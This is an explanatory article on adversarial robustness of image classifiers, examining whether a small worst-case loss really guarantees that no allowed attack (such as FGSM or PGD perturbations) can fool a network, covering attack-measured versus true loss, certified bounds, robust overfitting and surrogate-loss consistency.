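# Does a Small Worst-Case Loss Guarantee That No Allowed Attack Can Fool a Neural Network?

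## Worst-case loss, allowed attacks and the claim in dispute

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "hog" or "wombat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Research on adversarial robustness examines what these networks do when somebody alters the input to make them fail. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed to self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as places where such failures matter. They also claimed that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no attack within the agreed rules can fool the network. The claim depends on a precise meaning of "worst-case loss", and researchers usually report a different number.

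### One photograph of a pig

A classifier does not produce its label directly. Given an image $x$, a network with parameters $\theta$ computes one score for each of the $k$ classes, $h_\theta(x)_1, \dots, h_\theta(x)_k$, and the label is the class with the highest score. The scores can be any real numbers. To turn them into probabilities, one takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the correct class $y$ receives:

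$$L(\theta,x,y) = \log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp h_\theta(x)_j\Big) - h_\theta(x)_y$$

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward zero. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over a large set of labelled examples.

The online lesson *Introduction to adversarial robustness* tests a standard pretrained network, ResNet-50, on one photograph of a pig. On the unaltered photograph the loss is 0.0039, which means the network gives "hog" a probability of 99.6%. The lesson then keeps the network fixed and changes the photograph in 30 small steps that each push the loss up. No pixel value may end up more than ε = 2/255 of the full brightness range from its original value, which is two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The network then classifies the altered photograph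 as "wombat" with a probability of 99.99%, and the probability of "hog" falls to about one in a million.

The altered photograph is an adversarial example, meaning an input that has been changed within the rules and that the network misclassifies. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) credit earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues with the discovery, and report that on some datasets people cannot tell the altered image from the original. Random noise of the same size is less effective because its effects on the network's scores tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of every pixel's change so that the effects add up.

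### The rules, and the worst that can happen under them

The rules define an allowed set $S$, which contains every change $\delta$ that the attacker may add to an input. In the pig example, $S$ contains every change that shifts no pixel value by more than ε. This set is called an ℓ∞ ball. The other common choice, the ℓ2 ball, limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel shifts, to at most ε. Under that rule, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The same value of ε therefore allows quite different changes in the two cases.

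Neither ball contains every change that leaves a picture looking the same to a person. Small rotations, for example, fall outside both. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, the slides of a 2018 conference tutorial, call the choice of allowed changes an important question and then set it aside, roughly as most of the field has done. The set of allowed changes should at least be small enough that the correct label stays correct. Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may shift each one by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly.

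With the allowed set in place, the true worst-case loss of a network is

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ causes. The formula then averages these maxima over the distribution $D$ from which inputs come. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker may choose a different change for every image. The attacker chooses $\delta$ after $\theta$ is fixed, with full knowledge of the network. $\rho$ is also called the adversarial risk.

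Nobody can compute $\rho$ by checking every candidate. A colour image 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers. An attacker limited to whole brightness levels and ε = 2/255 has about five options for each, so the number of combinations has more than 105,000 digits. The loss also has many separate peaks within the allowed set, so climbing to the top of one does not show whether a higher one exists.

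### What an attack measures

What researchers do in practice is run an attack, a search procedure $A$ that looks for a damaging change and returns the one it settles on. Putting its output where the maximum stood gives the measured worst-case loss:

$$\hat\rho(\theta, A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x + A(\theta,x,y), y)\big]$$

The attack returns a member of $S$, and the loss there cannot exceed the highest loss over $S$. For each input, the measured loss is therefore at most the true worst-case loss. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, so $\hat\rho(\theta, A) \le \rho(\theta)$ for every attack $A$. The two are equal only if the attack finds a maximum on essentially every input.

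The pig photograph shows how large the gap in that inequality can be. Its loss was 0.0069 after five steps of the search, 0.016 after ten and 0.080 after fifteen, then jumped to 11.9 at step twenty and 13.97 at step twenty-five. Somebody who stopped after fifteen steps would have seen a network still 92% sure of "hog" and might well have called this image safe. Even the full run ended below its highest loss, since the final probability of "hog" corresponds to a loss of about 13.5. The true maximum for this photograph is at least 13.97, the highest loss the lesson prints, but the run gives no upper limit.

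In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast measuring worst-case loss with ordinary testing. The average loss on fresh test data is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in general. It can be too high or too low, and more data brings it closer. The measured worst-case loss can only be too low, and more test images don't correct it, because the error comes from the search. They call the difference between the true and measured worst-case loss, $\rho - \hat\rho$, the network's obscurity to that attack. High obscurity means that the attack misses many adversarial examples.

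### One step or many

The simplest attack in wide use takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss near $x$ as if it were a straight-line function of the input, so that a change $\delta$ adds $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$ to it, where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss responds to each pixel value. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the best move is to shift every one of them by the full ε, up where its rate is positive and down where it is negative:

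$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. For a two-class linear classifier with weights $w$, the straight-line assumption is exactly true. No allowed change can move the score by more than ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and FGSM moves it by exactly that much, so the measured loss equals the true worst-case loss. With thousands of pixels, the sum is large even when each weight is tiny. On handwritten 3s and 7s, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of such a classifier from 1.6% to 99%.

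Deep networks are not linear, and for them one step is a crude guess. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was built for speed and not to find the best possible change. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times at a smaller size α, recomputing the gradient at each new point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

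The symbol $\Pi_{x+S}$ stands for projection, which moves an image that has left the allowed set back to the nearest allowed point. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means reducing any pixel's total shift that is larger than ε to ε. Despite its name, the procedure steps in the direction that increases the loss. Attackers usually start from a random point in the allowed set and often repeat the run from several. One reason, according to the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, is that a network's loss can end up nearly flat exactly at the original image but steep a short distance away.

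### Training against an attack

Adversarial training tries to make the worst-case loss small. It repeatedly draws a batch of labelled images, attacks each one using the current network, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, is used to justify this method. It states that the gradient of a maximum with respect to $\theta$ is the ordinary gradient taken at the maximising point. The theorem requires the actual maximiser and a smooth loss, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for the networks they train. They rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images falls.

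The procedure, though, minimises $\hat\rho$, the loss measured for the particular attack inside the loop. That loss can fall either because the adversarial examples disappear or because the attack stops finding them.

The 2017 paper contains a clear case of the second. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using FGSM to alter the training images and allowing shifts of 8 brightness levels. The average training loss on FGSM examples fell to 0.0056. The network classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images correctly, which is suspicious because it managed only 90.3% on unaltered ones. Against PGD, with the same allowed set, its accuracy was 0.0%. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow range of altered images that the network can learn to recognise them. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and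 Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) strongly discourage using FGSM for attack or defence.

Training with PGD produced a much better network, though its accuracy figures looked worse. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. All three attacks were run on the same network with the same allowed set, and differed only in how well they searched that set.

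### Accuracy from above and from below

Those percentages are attacked accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Every attacked accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an input is still counted as correct if an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an attack as a search procedure whose failure may mean either that the model is robust or that the search missed something. For the network just described, the twenty-step attack shows that true robust accuracy on the test set is at most 45.8%.

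A lower bound comes from a verifier, a program that tries to prove, for one input, that no allowed change alters the network's decision. Some verifiers solve the maximisation exactly, which quickly becomes very slow as networks grow. Others solve an easier problem whose worst case is guaranteed to be at least as bad as the real one, so if that worst case is harmless, the input is safe. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the network is right and the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound because a proof attempt can fail on a safe input.

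$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}$$

Work on certified training now tends to report both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, gives certified accuracy alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and notes that the AutoAttack figure can never be lower. Suppose an attack leaves 46 images in 100 correctly classified and a verifier proves 30 of those 46 safe. The other 16 are undecided, because the attack failed on them but the verifier did not prove that every allowed attack would fail.

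### The sentence from 2017

In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote that reducing the adversarial loss, their term for the worst-case loss, to a small value "gives a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network". They argued that this holds by definition, because if the highest loss over the allowed set is small, the loss is small for every change in the set, and so no allowed change can produce an adversarial example.

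This is hard to dispute as a statement about $\rho$, subject to some conditions on what counts as small and on what an average implies about a single input. It is false as a statement about $\hat\rho$, and the FGSM-trained network in the same paper is a counterexample. Mądry and colleagues concede in their introduction that one can never be certain an attack has found the most damaging change, and right after stating the guarantee they say it is unclear whether anyone can find a good solution in reasonable time. So the disagreement is over what would justify claiming the guarantee that comes with a small $\rho$ after computing a small $\hat\rho$ or something else.

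Mądry and colleagues consider a strong gradient search good enough because they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much higher losses than PGD does. On a stricter view, only a mathematical proof is enough because, as *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes, certificates limit where adversarial examples can exist regardless of which attack anyone tries. Uesato and colleagues count a failed search as evidence only if it would have found an adversarial example had there been one.

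## What follows from a small worst-case loss, and what does not

Suppose the inner maximum is known exactly for every input, so it does not matter whether an attack can find it. For a single input, the 2017 guarantee then holds by definition when the loss is below a threshold that is easy to derive. But Mądry and colleagues stated the guarantee for an average over a distribution that nobody can observe in full, and they did not specify how small the loss must be. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on which inputs the average covers and how small that average is.

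### One input

The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so it is below ln 2 (about 0.693) exactly when that probability is above one half. Every other class then has a probability below one half, so the network picks the correct class. If the highest loss over the allowed set is below ln 2, the network therefore classifies the input correctly under every allowed change.

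The argument also runs backwards. Let $m$ be the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. On an input that the network gets wrong, the margin is zero or negative (counting ties as mistakes), and so

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp(h_j-h_y)\Big)\;\ge\;\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)\;\ge\;\ln 2$$

Every mistake therefore costs at least ln 2.

The converse fails when there are more than two classes, because a network can then answer correctly with a loss above ln 2. For example, if a network with ten classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09, its answer is right, but its loss is 1.66, more than twice ln 2. With $k$ classes, the correct one can still have the highest probability at any loss below ln $k$, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Above ln $k$, some other class must have a higher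 probability. Between ln 2 and ln $k$, the loss alone does not determine whether the answer is right.

The network can classify the allowed image with the highest loss correctly and still misclassify another allowed image. Suppose there are three classes and two allowed changes to the same photograph. After the first change, the network gives the correct class 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, so its answer is correct and the loss is 0.92. After the second, it gives the correct class 0.45 and a rival 0.55, so its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Someone who checked the label only at the maximum loss would miss the adversarial example. The margin is a better measure for a single input, because the input is safe exactly when its smallest margin over the allowed set is positive.

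### An average over many inputs

Call an input foolable if some allowed change makes the network misclassify it. Inputs that the network gets wrong without any change count too, since the attacker may leave an input alone. Each foolable input has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2, and the others have at least zero, because cross-entropy is never negative. The average $\rho$ is therefore at least ln 2 times the share of foolable inputs, which rearranges to

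$$\text{share of foolable inputs} \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\ln 2}$$

This is an instance of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves a two-class version for a wide family of loss functions. The divisor in that version is the loss at a margin of zero, which is ln 2 for cross-entropy.

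A worst-case loss of 0.01 thus allows up to 1.44% of inputs to be foolable. The fraction reaches 1.44% only if every foolable input is right at the threshold and every other input has a loss of essentially zero. Confident failures have much higher losses. The altered pig photograph reached a loss of 13.97, and if all foolable inputs were like it, an average of 0.01 would mean that only 0.07% were foolable. The average loss is the same in both cases, although the foolable fractions differ by a factor of twenty. Once $\rho$ reaches 0.693, the bound is 100% and therefore useless.

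An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter needs only one foolable input, so showing that a small share of inputs can be fooled is much weaker than showing that no allowed attack works. To rule out every failure among $n$ particular inputs from the average alone, the average must be below ln 2/$n$. The $n$ losses then add up to less than ln 2, so each is below ln 2. For 10,000 inputs, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the average has to be below about 0.00007. If the worst-case loss for each input is known, checking that each one is below ln 2 is enough, and all 10,000 inputs could pass that check with an average of 0.5.

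The worst-case loss $\rho$, averaged over a whole distribution, is always above zero because a network with finite scores always leaves some probability for the wrong classes. The bound on the share of inputs that an allowed attack can fool is therefore above zero too. Mądry and colleagues write that a network with "(nearly) vanishing risk" is perfectly robust to the attacks in question, but a nearly vanishing risk implies only a low failure rate.

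### Inputs that nobody has tested

Suppose all 10,000 test inputs pass, each with a worst-case loss below ln 2. If the true share of foolable inputs in the distribution is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/10000} \approx 0.0003$$

If a network has no failures on 10,000 test inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that classifies a million images a day would receive about 300 that an allowed attack could make it misclassify. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million test inputs without a failure.

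The calculation assumes that the test inputs come independently from the same distribution as later inputs and had no influence on the network. It also works only for the share of failures. No finite test can bound the true average loss $\rho$ from above, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and an input too rare to appear in the sample could have a loss large enough to dominate the average.

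### Training images are a different matter

Mądry and colleagues (2017) trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with PGD and report a loss of 0.0218 on the altered training images. They describe such figures as the value of their worst-case problem, but they define that problem as an average over the whole data distribution, not just the training images. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, so if the training attack had found the true maxima, Markov's inequality would imply that allowed attacks could fool the network on at most 3.1% of the training images. The same seven-step attack fooled the network on half of the test images, so the average loss on the attacked test images was at least 0.35, about sixteen times the training figure.

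The wide network's much lower training loss led to little improvement on new images. The narrower network had a training loss of 1.11, about fifty times higher, but still classified 43.7% of test images correctly under the twenty-step attack, compared with 45.8% for the wide one.

A network can have a small worst-case loss on its training images without being robust on others, because it may have fitted those particular images. This would be true even if the attack used in training were perfect and gave the exact worst-case loss.

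### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter tracked this gap during training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and attacked the test images at each stage with ten steps of PGD. Shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter adjustments), the network misclassified 43.2% of the attacked test images. After that, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but the error on attacked test images rose to 51.4% by the end of training. They call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test performance usually keeps improving even when a network fits its training set completely.

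The effect appeared on every dataset tested, including SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs).

| Dataset | Allowed set | Lowest test error under attack during training | Test error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
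| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Among networks from a single training run, the one with the lower worst-case training loss can be less robust. Larger networks did better on test images but showed the same decline. Stopping training early was the most reliable remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, monitored the error on them, and recovered almost all of the lost robustness. On a smaller network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best moment in hindsight. Penalties on large parameters and the usual ways of varying the training images did no better than stopping early. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, reduced the error to 40.2%.

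They also warn against the practice, common by then, of using the test set to choose when to stop training. A test set used this way has influenced the network, so the confidence calculation for 10,000 inputs no longer strictly applies.

Later work offers a partial explanation for the decline. One factor is the size of the allowed set. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports severe overfitting on CIFAR-10 at larger ε and much less at ε = 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that a network classified robustly at its best point in training but not at the end. The final network still classified most of these images correctly when they were unaltered, but its accuracy on them fell to nearly zero as the attacker's budget rose to the full ε. The proposed explanation is that the network learns the genuine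 features of each class but also memorises noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit. Similarly, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that, in the model it analyses, adding hard examples to the training set raises accuracy on unaltered hard test examples but lowers accuracy on the same examples under attack.

Part of the problem is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data. However, *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there are networks with arbitrarily small worst-case training error that also do well on new data, provided that the classes are well separated and the data and the allowed changes meet certain conditions.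 The result does not show that training finds such networks. The paper also concludes that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

Showing a network each training image only once keeps memorisation out of the training loss, because the loss is always computed on images that are new to the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 run that did this using only synthetic images and beat the previous best result. However, those images follow the distribution of the image generator, not that of real photographs. The paper also predicts that current methods would need thousands of years of supercomputer time to match human robustness on CIFAR-10.

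### A certificate for the population loss

Can anyone bound the worst-case loss over the whole distribution using the training images alone? Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, show that it is possible, at a price. They replace the hard limit on each change with a charge. The attacker may move an image anywhere but pays γ times the squared distance, so the worst case for one image becomes

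$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2\big\}$$

Now let the attacker move the images of the whole distribution $D$, subject to an average squared distance of at most $r$. However the attacker spends this budget, the resulting average loss is at most the average of $\phi_\gamma$ plus the total charge, which is at most $\gamma r$. The average of $\phi_\gamma$ over $D$ is unknown, but the $n$ training images give an estimate of it. With an allowance $e_n$ for sampling error, the certificate reads

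$$\text{worst average loss within budget } r\;\le\;\gamma r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+e_n$$

The inequality holds with a chosen probability, say 95%, for all parameter settings at once. It therefore remains valid for a network fitted to those same images, which the training loss alone does not guarantee. It also covers the ordinary ℓ2 ball, because if no image moves by more than ε, the average squared distance is at most ε². Setting $r$ = ε² therefore bounds the usual $\rho$.

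An attacker with an average budget is stronger than one with a limit per image, because the attacker can use most of the budget on the few images where it does the most damage. This makes the bound looser. A more serious limitation is that the right-hand side can be computed only if the maximum in $\phi_\gamma$ can. Sinha and colleagues ensure this by requiring the loss to be smooth and γ to exceed a measure of how sharply the loss curves. The expression inside the maximum then has a single peak, which gradient steps reliably reach. But a large γ corresponds to little robustness, and the smoothness condition excludes the ReLU, a common building block that replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink at zero.

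The allowance $e_n$ is the other weak point. In the version for networks with $d$ parameters, it grows like $\sqrt{d/n}$. For ten million parameters and 50,000 images, this term is about 14 before any other constants, while the loss threshold for a mistake is 0.69. Sinha and colleagues accept that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave $e_n$ out of their plots of the certificate. For ResNet-50, their curvature estimate was so high that the guarantee was vacuous. They then kept the theory intact only by running the method on features extracted by a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50, so the certificate covered changes to those features, not to pixels.

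Training on $\phi_\gamma$ does not prevent robust overfitting either. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds that methods of this family overfit, as standard adversarial training does, mainly because they ignore statistical error, and proposes including that error in the training problem. The certificate accounts for statistical error through $e_n$, but $e_n$ is too large to be useful in practice.

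### Close to zero, or close to the best attainable value

On some tasks no classifier can reach a worst-case loss near zero. If two images from different classes are close enough for their allowed sets to overlap, an attacker can turn both into the same picture. The network must divide its probability between the two labels, so its average loss on the pair is at least ln 2. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that links every such pair in a two-class training set and computes the lowest worst-case loss any classifier could achieve on that set.

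For handwritten 3s and 7s with an ℓ2 budget, the minimum worst-case loss was zero up to ε of about 3. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, it was zero up to about 4. At larger budgets it rises towards ln 2, the loss from guessing, which is then the best strategy. These minima were computed on the training images. A finite sample can miss overlaps between classes that exist in the full distribution, so the true minimum may be higher.

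At ε = 5 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the lowest attainable loss was 0.401, and adversarial training reached 0.451, as measured with AutoAttack. Although this loss is close to optimal, Markov's inequality still allows up to 65% of the inputs to be foolable. Bhagoji and colleagues found that networks' error rates were much further from the optimum than their losses were.

So a loss near its minimum is different from a loss near zero, as research on surrogate losses shows. A surrogate loss is a smooth quantity, such as cross-entropy, that training minimises because the share of errors is too hard to minimise directly. Researchers call it consistent if driving it to its lowest attainable value always drives the share of errors to its lowest value too. Cross-entropy is consistent in ordinary classification but not in the adversarial setting.

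*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a counterexample adapted from earlier work by Meunier and colleagues. Two equally common classes are spread uniformly over the same ball, and the attacker may move any point to any other point in it. No classifier can do better than always giving the same answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the lowest attainable worst-case loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. Suppose a network's output, the score of the first class minus that of the second, is +0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can make the network misclassify every point by keeping the first class off the centre and moving the second class onto it, yet the worst-case loss is only 0.698. Shrinking the output towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the optimum, but the attacker can still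 fool the network on every input.

The trouble comes from scores near zero, where cross-entropy barely distinguishes a narrow win from a narrow defeat. Writing $\phi(m)$ for the loss at margin $m$, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a surrogate is consistent for all two-class distributions exactly when some $m$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\phi(m)+\tfrac12\phi(-m)<\phi(0)$$

No convex function can satisfy this, because the average of its values at $m$ and $-m$ is always at least its value at 0. This rules out cross-entropy, which is convex in the margin. The ramp loss does satisfy it. That loss equals 1 for every mistake and falls linearly to zero as the margin grows to a fixed width.

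These results assume that the learner can choose any function. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) studied restricted families, such as linear models and networks with one hidden layer. They found that no continuous surrogate is consistent for those families without assumptions about the data. The ramp loss is consistent under extra conditions, chiefly that some member of the family attains the lowest possible loss. They conclude that minimising the losses commonly used in practice may not reduce adversarial error.

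This undermines the argument that a network must be about as robust as possible because its loss is about as low as possible. The threshold at ln 2 and the bound $\rho/\ln 2$ still hold, since they concern the loss itself and not its distance from a minimum. Frank shows when the argument also holds. If some classifier is perfectly robust, as when the two classes lie at least 2ε apart, the lowest attainable loss is zero, so the loss equals its distance from the minimum. In noisier cases, the excess loss above the minimum still bounds the excess errors, provided that under the best possible attack neither label is ever close to a 50% chance of being correct. This bound gets looser as the noise increases. When each input has a one-in-four chance of carrying the less likely label, an excess loss of 0.01 allows up to 20 percentage points of excess errors, compared with 1.44 points when the minimum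 is zero.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

For the 2017 sentence to be true of a particular network, all of these premises are necessary:

1. The allowed set contains every change that the attacker will make, and the original label is still correct after each of them.
2. The reported loss is the true maximum over that set or an upper bound on it.
3. The loss function is never negative and charges at least a known amount for every mistake, which for cross-entropy is ln 2.
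4. The loss is small compared with that amount: below ln 2 for one input, or below ln 2/$n$ on average for $n$ inputs. A larger average limits only the share of foolable inputs.
5. The loss is close to zero, and not merely close to the lowest value that any classifier could attain.
6. The average covers the inputs that matter. A training loss covers the training images. A test result extends to new inputs only if the test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution and played no part in choosing the network, and even then it leaves a small possible failure rate.
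7. The attacker faces the same network, with the same parameters and the same arithmetic, as the one that produced the number.

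## The view that a strong gradient search is good enough

Although PGD gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, Mądry and colleagues treat a thorough PGD search as sufficient. Their experiments suggest that any peaks in the loss that PGD misses are either about as high as the ones it finds or too hard for a practical attacker to find.

### A hundred thousand starting points

Earlier researchers had given up on finding the highest of the loss's many peaks and relied on one-step attacks such as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues instead surveyed the peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each of ten test images, five from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each run continued until the loss stopped rising. They did this for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained against PGD.

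For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose at a similar pace from every starting point and levelled off after a small number of steps.

The runs ended at different peaks. The distances between end points were close to those between random points in the ball, and the angles between them were near 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the ball seems to contain very many peaks of nearly equal height, scattered throughout it. Some of PGD's changes even pointed partly against the gradient at the original image.

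The 100,000 runs would almost certainly have found any much higher peak that attracted more than a tiny share of starting points. But ten images are a small sample, and all the runs used the same procedure and loss, so they could all miss the same peak. Random starts may also be less varied than they look, since distant points in the ball can produce similar scores. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) describes a way to choose starting points that give more varied network scores. With 20 restarts and the same number of steps, this lowered a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 46.06% to 44.45%.

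### From clustered losses to a conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find inputs with significantly higher loss than those PGD finds. They call such an attacker a first-order adversary, since a gradient consists of first derivatives. If they are right, a network that is robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack.

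They concede that their experiments do not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss, but reply that gradient methods, which are what people use, would have trouble finding them. This narrows the original guarantee from all allowed attacks to first-order attacks.

Mądry and colleagues defend the weaker promise by comparing it with modern cryptography, which assumes that an attacker can do only a feasible (polynomial) amount of computation. The comparison is loose, because cryptographers limit how much an attacker can compute but not the method, whereas a first-order adversary can use only gradients. Somebody who has the network's parameters could also try random changes or run an exact solver. Mądry and colleagues answer that too little is known about the computational difficulty of machine-learning problems to set the limit in computing time, and that nearly all optimisation in the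 field relies on gradients.

Theory supports a similarly restricted promise. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyse adversarial training with an arbitrary attack $A$. They prove that, for a wide enough network,

$$\min_{t\le T} L_A(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta\in B} L_*(\theta)+\eta$$

Here $L_A$ is the training loss measured with $A$, $L_*$ is the true worst-case training loss, $\theta_t$ are the parameters after $t$ training steps, $B$ is a region around the initial parameters and $\eta$ is a small number chosen in advance. The left side contains the measured loss rather than the true one. The theorem holds even for an "attack" that returns every image unaltered, so it cannot imply that the trained network's true worst-case loss is small. As Gao and colleagues note, training against PGD produces a network that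 PGD cannot fool. Extending this result to other attacks requires something like the conjecture.

### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to shift by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy under attack depended on how hard they searched:

| PGD steps | Random starts | Attacked accuracy |
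|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The error rate rises from 6.8% in the first row to 10.7% in the last, an increase of more than half. This can happen even when the losses are clustered, because a slightly higher peak is enough to change the label of an image that is already close to being misclassified.

Later attacks lowered accuracy by less. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest run by Mądry's group, released a network trained in the same way. Its accuracy was 92.52% under PGD with 100 steps and 89.62% with 50 random starts. By August 2021 the best submitted attack had lowered this to 88.00%. Plain gradient search can come close to that record with enough computation. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, reached 88.21% with 1,800 restarts of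 1,000 steps each.

PGD failed much more badly when Mądry and colleagues took their MNIST network, which they had trained for the ℓ∞ ball, and changed the allowed set to an ℓ2 ball. PGD could not find adversarial examples even at large budgets such as ε = 4.5. Changes of that size can alter which digit a person sees, so the network was unlikely to be that robust. They then tried a decision-based attack, which uses only the network's answers and no gradients. Under this attack, the network was far more fragile than the PGD results had implied, though still more robust than one with ordinary training.

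The probable cause is in the network's first layer. Of its 32 filters, training had left only three in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\;\alpha x-\beta)$$

for one pixel value $x$ at a time, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The output is exactly zero until the pixel is bright enough. Against shifts of at most 0.3 this is a real defence, because a dark enough pixel never reaches the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker has other options. With a budget of 1.5, for example, the attacker can move just four pixels by 0.75 each, which may carry them over the threshold. But below the threshold the filter's slope is zero, so the gradient gives PGD no reason to push those four pixels. This is gradient masking, a property that makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

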